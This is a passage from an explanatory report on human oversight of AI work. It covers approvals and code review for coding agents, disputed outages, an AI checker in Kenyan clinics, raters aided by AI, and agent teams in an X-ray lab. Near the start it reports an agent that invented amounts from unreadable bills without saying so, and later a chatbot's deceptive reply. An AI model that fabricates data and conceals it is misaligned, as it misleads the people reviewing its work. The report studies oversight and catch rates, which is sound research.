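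The slowdown is weak evidence, however. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves roughly three people who used it for whole tasks. These people also chose to work that way, and Wang and colleagues note that people who did so tended to have less expertise in the task, so they might have been slow anyway.

In the same study, agents also did the tasks alone. They finished 88.3% faster than people on tasks that both completed successfully, but they succeeded much less often. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who looked only at the finished spreadsheet would have had no reason to doubt it. The best results came from dividing the work. In one data analysis task, a person found the right files and the agent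 did the rest, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

Those agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date. Newer agents need less correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the company's agent, Claude Code, doubled its success rate on employees' hardest tasks, while employees went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. A programmer who hands over a whole task today may therefore save time even after checking the work. But fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer errors, and a faster agent produces more code for someone to read.

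### What people do with permission requests

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. As people gain experience, more of them turn this off. According to Anthropic, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

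Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). This is encouraging, but interruptions reflect only the problems that people noticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up earlier.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a careful person would approve them. To measure the catch rate, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and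 about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was comparing the requests with "auto mode", an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands and that it was about to make the default for most individual and team subscribers. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low catch rate on an obviously dangerous command. Many users were already avoiding the requests, and 62% had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

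Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People who have stopped reading routine requests may find it hard to get back into the habit.

### Who reviews the agents' code

The later stage is easier to study because a pull request leaves a public record of its review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.4%. People's pull requests often go unreviewed too. The table compares agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both, using shares calculated from the study's counts.

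| | Opened by agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviews by people only | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI tool | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviews of agent-written and human-written code about equally often. They more often reviewed agent-written code alongside an AI reviewer, and a quarter of their comments told an AI tool what to do. Some of them may have read the code carefully before giving those instructions. Even where no human review was recorded, the programmer who requested the change may have read it before opening the pull request. However, the study counted a comment such as "looks good to me" as human review.

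Other research is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which people intervened in a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from people, and the typical pull request from either had no comments on specific lines. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about how large the pull requests are and how much effort they take to review, depending on which agents and projects each study included.

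Company data suggest that reviewers are struggling to keep up. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the analytics firm Faros AI compared periods of low and high AI use at organisations with a combined 22,000 developers. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. Faros AI sells tools for measuring developers' work, and factors other than AI use may have changed between the periods. The longer times could also reflect a queue rather than more careful reading. Both results would be expected if reviewers had too much to read, with some changes waiting and others being merged without review.

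None of these studies counted how many errors the reviewers found and how many they missed, so they do not give a catch rate.

### Disputed outages

Public accounts of outages rarely agree on what part AI played. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, cited a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon briefing had described a "trend of incidents", with AI-assisted changes among the causes. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve such changes.

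Amazon denied that it had introduced any new approval rule. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that the reference to AI was missing from the later one.

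Even by Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error, but the company blamed its own systems for letting one person's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. It gave a similar explanation for a December 2025 disruption to a cloud service that tracks customers' costs. The Financial Times had blamed an AI coding tool, whereas Amazon said someone had set the access rights wrongly and the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both explanations can be true, because an agent's access rights determine how much damage its mistakes can do.

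In November 2026 several large American banks and the National Security Agency had outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed security patches. AI had found the security flaws, and people were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

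Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff lack the time to test every update fully, but he did not consider this a failure of implementation, because leaving a known flaw open can be worse than a short outage. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked AI to that month's worldwide Microsoft outage or the four-hour halt in American flight departures.

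### Better places for human attention

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its permission requests. Some users may have rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan does give them something substantive to disagree with. An employer could replace most routine permission requests with approval of the plan and of any irreversible action. This would not be enough on its own, because an approved plan does not show what the agent then did.

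Tests can reveal an agent's misunderstanding of the requirements if someone other than the agent writes them. An agent that treats a refund as a cancellation may write a test with the same mistake, and its code will pass. A person who writes tests from the requirements, before seeing the code, is more likely to ask what should happen when a charge and a refund are equal. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code.

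Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on writing clean code, described a similar approach in July 2026. He had stopped reading his agents' code and instead constrained the agents with tests and other measures. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, reports that Martin later backed away from part of this approach, but concedes that reading code never caught every mistake. Martin's methods included mutation testing, in which software deliberately adds small faults to the code to see whether the tests detect them. This is similar to planting errors to see whether a human checker catches them, except that it measures the tests.

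Smaller changes are easier to check because a person can see what each one should do. The developers in the interviews split work into pieces they could test separately, partly for this reason. But even in single functions, people in the silent-defect experiment missed 61% of the mistakes. Splitting work into smaller changes also means more reviews, and the testers who had already answered 50 requests were the worst at refusing a dangerous one.

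A team could also require whoever submits a change to explain it. One developer read every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Having to explain the code would probably have exposed the second developer's difficulty. The explanation should include what could go wrong and which test would reveal it, because most people in the experiment failed at that step. It should also come from the person, because an agent can write a fluent explanation of code its user does not understand.

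Advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners, which gives some support to requiring sign-off by a senior engineer, the rule that Amazon denies introducing. But there are few senior engineers, and they would be reading code that neither they nor their junior colleagues wrote. If they had to approve every AI-assisted change, they would soon face as many requests as the testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands. The rule makes more sense for changes that could bring down a whole service, if the engineers have enough time to test them.

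## AI as the checker in clinics, rating work and a laboratory

There are too few senior engineers to test every change an agent makes, and many other fields are also short of experts. Having AI do some of the checking can ease the shortage. But an AI checker can pass bad work or object to good work, and someone has to catch those errors too. Studies of Kenyan clinics, paid rating work and an X-ray laboratory show that the results can vary widely.

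### A second opinion that interrupts only when necessary

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of the patients are seen by clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes during the visit.

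The officer records the patient's history, orders tests, enters a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. Whenever the officer finishes one of these fields and moves on, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns one of three signals:

- a green tick, meaning no concerns;
- a yellow bell, meaning a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore;
- a red pop-up, meaning a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

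In this augmentation-style design, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, much as the Aberdeen screening readers did. The separation is less complete than in Aberdeen because a comment on the history can influence the diagnosis that follows.

Penda had to experiment with the timing of the check. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version of the tool ran only when officers pressed a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits.

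### Fewer errors, after a lot of coaching

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not. The AI ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. The main results come from March and April 2025.

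| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Many errors remained even with AI. These figures imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with AI, compared with 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49% of visits with AI, compared with 57% without it.

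The tool helped much less in its first month. Officers with and without it ended 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, though those without it never saw the alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Penda made the software faster because slow responses were arriving too late to be useful. It also appointed colleagues to coach the officers and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

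That rate is a risky target for staff because it rises just as much when an officer rightly rejects a bad alert as when one ignores a good alert. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so the pressure to resolve them probably did more good than harm. But ranking officers by how often they resolve alerts discourages them from overriding the AI when it is wrong. Penda could instead have officers record why they left an alert unresolved, as Ericsson's engineers did when software sent them the wrong fault report.

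Officers with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which at least one field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for officers without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. Those with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or just to write notes that passed the software's checks.

The same doubt applies to the main results, because the doctors rated only written notes. An alert could improve the rating by prompting an officer to write down more, without improving the care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis, and several authors work at OpenAI or Penda.

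*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the dependence on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after AI feedback. Doctors who had treated the same patients assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also compared the plans with laboratory results.

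### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Penda's clinics that measured whether patients recovered. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit or harm to the average patient, but not a small one. The notes improved again with AI, and experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

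An average over thousands of patients can hide a few who benefit greatly. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed in a boy. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis, and the boy may need surgery. Such diagnoses are valuable, but counting them would require a far larger trial.

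### Who catches the checker's errors

AI Consult can be wrong by raising an alert about a good decision or by giving a bad one a green tick. Clinical officers have a fair chance of catching a mistaken alert, because it prompts them to reconsider a decision they have just made and the patient is usually still there.

An expert panel in the later trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 150 of the 232 that officers ignored were good. Officers therefore ignored good alerts more often than they followed bad ones.

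The panel also judged 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about the advice unjustified. Officers had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those, so they had refused it outright in at most a third. Perhaps the panel thought officers should have followed more of it.

Missing alerts are harder to handle. Korom and colleagues compared the AI's final signal for each part of the visit with the doctors' ratings. The table shows how often the doctors found an error.

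| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were useful guides to risk except for tests, where they gave the officer almost no information. But in a third of the visits where the AI flagged no concerns about the treatment, the doctors still found an error. Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement between doctors, but probably not all.

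Nobody in Penda's routine is well placed to catch these mistakes. The officer made the mistake without noticing, and the tick may make it seem that nothing is wrong. The expert panel reviewed only red alerts, so it could not find these mistakes either. A senior clinician could review a random sample of green visits each week, without seeing the tick, to learn what both the officer and the AI tend to miss.

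### Raters who repeated the AI's errors

Penda's officers wrote down their own decisions before the AI commented, but people who rate AI outputs often see the AI's help together with the question. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether statements about a culture were true.

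Each item received three judgements under each of three conditions:

- no AI help;
- three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a short reason for each, in random order;
- a series of smaller questions from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the AI's own answers filled in where it was confident.

The researchers took the most common of the three raters' answers as the human verdict. They also had each model answer every item alone, to separate the items it got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often the human verdict was correct. The figures in the second column can be derived from the other published results.

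| Condition | When the AI alone was right | When the AI alone was wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The third column is close to a catch rate, and it fell by about two-fifths with either kind of help. Overall accuracy hardly moved because the AI was right more often than wrong. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of items correctly. Its help raised human accuracy on those items by 7.3 points and lowered it on the other 34.7% by 16.1 points:

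0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

With Gemini, the same sum gives a gain of 2 points.

On one item, raters who saw AI suggestions did worse than raters who didn't. A chatbot had given a user an answer that assumed he was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no such information. All three unaided raters called this reply deceptive, which was the reference answer. Sonnet's suggestions gave a reason for calling the reply deceptive and a reason for calling it honest, and two of the three raters who saw them judged it honest.

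Offering alternatives was meant to prevent this, but on the deception items where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, since raters did not know which candidate it preferred and so were not simply deferring to its ranking. Gemini's approach was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the questions about culture it filled in 96% of the answers itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

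The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Raters took part in separate studies for each condition, and it is unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned them at random. The AI was counted as wrong based on the answer it gave alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two sets of questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping raters. Help was also sometimes valuable. On a set of questions about fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

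### Overlap between human and AI errors

A second judge is most useful when the two judges make different mistakes. Only the unaided raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78% of items, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only the raters got right.

Shi and colleagues measure overlap by comparing how often both judges are wrong with how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated:

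overlap = *P*(both wrong) − *P*(person wrong) × *P*(AI wrong)

Here *P* is a share of all items. Without help, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items. The expected share was 13%, so the overlap was 9 points. Some overlap is natural because some items are hard for both. When people had Sonnet's candidate answers, both were wrong on about 28% of items while the expected share barely changed. The overlap therefore grew to about 14 points, which means the help had made people's errors more like Sonnet's.

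Unaided people could still add more to either model's accuracy than a second AI could. On the items set aside for testing, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing correctly between people and either model.

### Why combining verdicts by formula added little

Nobody knows in advance which judge to believe, so the researchers tested rules for choosing between them across 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and pairs of judges. One rule was to take the answer given with more confidence. Another was to use the human answer only when the AI's confidence fell below a cutoff, and a third was to predict from both confidence levels which answer was right. Even the rule that turned out best in each combination was, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better single judge.

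The arithmetic explains why this is difficult:

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + AI errors replaced by right human answers − right AI answers replaced by human errors

A rule that trusts people more will usually increase both of the last two terms. It helps only if it can tell the two apart. Confidence was a weak guide: given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was less informative, at 64%.

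Confidence is least useful when the AI makes the same error consistently. On tasks that were unsafe for the robot, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. A rule that settled ties in the AI's favour therefore rejected 39 correct human answers. With Gemini, the third rule always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected the AI.

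In Agarwal's fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about did raise accuracy a little. That experiment used only one kind of case, whereas these rules had to work across eight very different sets of questions. Any such rule also treats the two verdicts as final. If a rater calls a message deceptive and the AI calls it honest, the rule picks one without anyone rereading the message.

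Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgement first, or showing people evidence without the AI's verdict. They cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. They did not test either approach themselves.

### A scientist and five AI agents

In three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours, one scientist and a team of AI agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State mapped the structure of thin films made of tiny crystals (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*). Disagreements usually led someone to go back to the data or the code.

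The scientist instructed a lead agent, which passed work to four specialist agents. One ran the X-ray instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next and one produced reports and plots. The agents wrote the code and did most of the work, so this was closer to a replacement-style design, but the scientist kept setting goals and questioning results.

The researchers used AI to trace 392 corrections through the team's messages. The table combines the three sessions and leaves out 36 corrections of errors that no message had introduced.

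| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught it themselves | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |

In the lead agent's and scientist's rows, the last column covers any of the four specialists.

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. For example, the scientist had named the wrong data folder and given one value that was off by a factor of ten. The analysis agent also used calibration data to show that the scientist's figure for the distance to the detector was inaccurate. The agents did nearly all the repairs, so the scientist reported only one fix.

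The scientist made fewer than one in six of the 392 catches, but some were of problems the agents had overlooked. For example, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a grid 0.05 mm apart. The agent that chose the positions then found and corrected the fault in its code.

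The scientist also noticed that measurements were drifting towards areas with a hexagonal structure when the team wanted a layered one. In another case, the software reported the direction of the crystals in places where the data had no peak to calculate it from. Code can produce results like these without raising an error, so catching them takes someone who knows what the sample should look like.

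The agents also caught many of one another's errors, even though they all ran mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. One reason may be that they had different information. In the second session, the lead agent had less working memory than in the other sessions, and the specialists often corrected what it said about their programs. Two copies of a model may well make the same mistake when they read the same text, but a copy that also has the program's log can find an error that the other could not.

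The messages show only the errors that somebody noticed, so these counts are not catch rates. The results also come from one scientist at one instrument. Anthropic made both the agents' model and the model that did the audit. However, two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, and a person confirmed 18 of the 21 they checked. Some corrections were minor, as 32% to 41% in each session needed only a clarification.

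### Order, overlap and a fresh look

The three arrangements differ in who judged first, how far errors overlapped and what people did when they disagreed with the AI.

| | Did the person judge first? | Did human and AI errors overlap? | What happened after a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's clinics | Yes, in each field | Yes, the officer and AI both missed some errors | The officer had to acknowledge a red alert, but not to examine the patient again |
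| Raters with AI help | No, the help came with the question | Yes, and more so with help | The rater picked an answer, or a formula picked a verdict |
| X-ray team | Sometimes, when setting goals or giving instructions | Unknown, but each side caught errors the other had missed | Someone usually checked the plots, code, logs or calibration data |

Judging before seeing the AI's answer keeps the AI's errors from influencing a person's view, but it doesn't help catch errors that both make. Penda's officers gave their own answer in every field, and a third of the treatments with a green tick still had a problem. The X-ray scientist often judged only after the agents had done the work. The plot helped by showing where the instrument had actually measured, so the scientist didn't have to choose between the agents' report and a hunch.

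Penda's officers can also gather new evidence, by asking the patient another question, repeating an examination or ordering a test. Each alert gives a reason and a suggested action, and an officer can accept the action without gathering any. Penda could show only the reason, such as a missing temperature or a drug that does not fit the diagnosis, in a random half of its yellow alerts. Comparing the two halves would show whether officers go back to the patient more often when an alert identifies a problem without suggesting an action.
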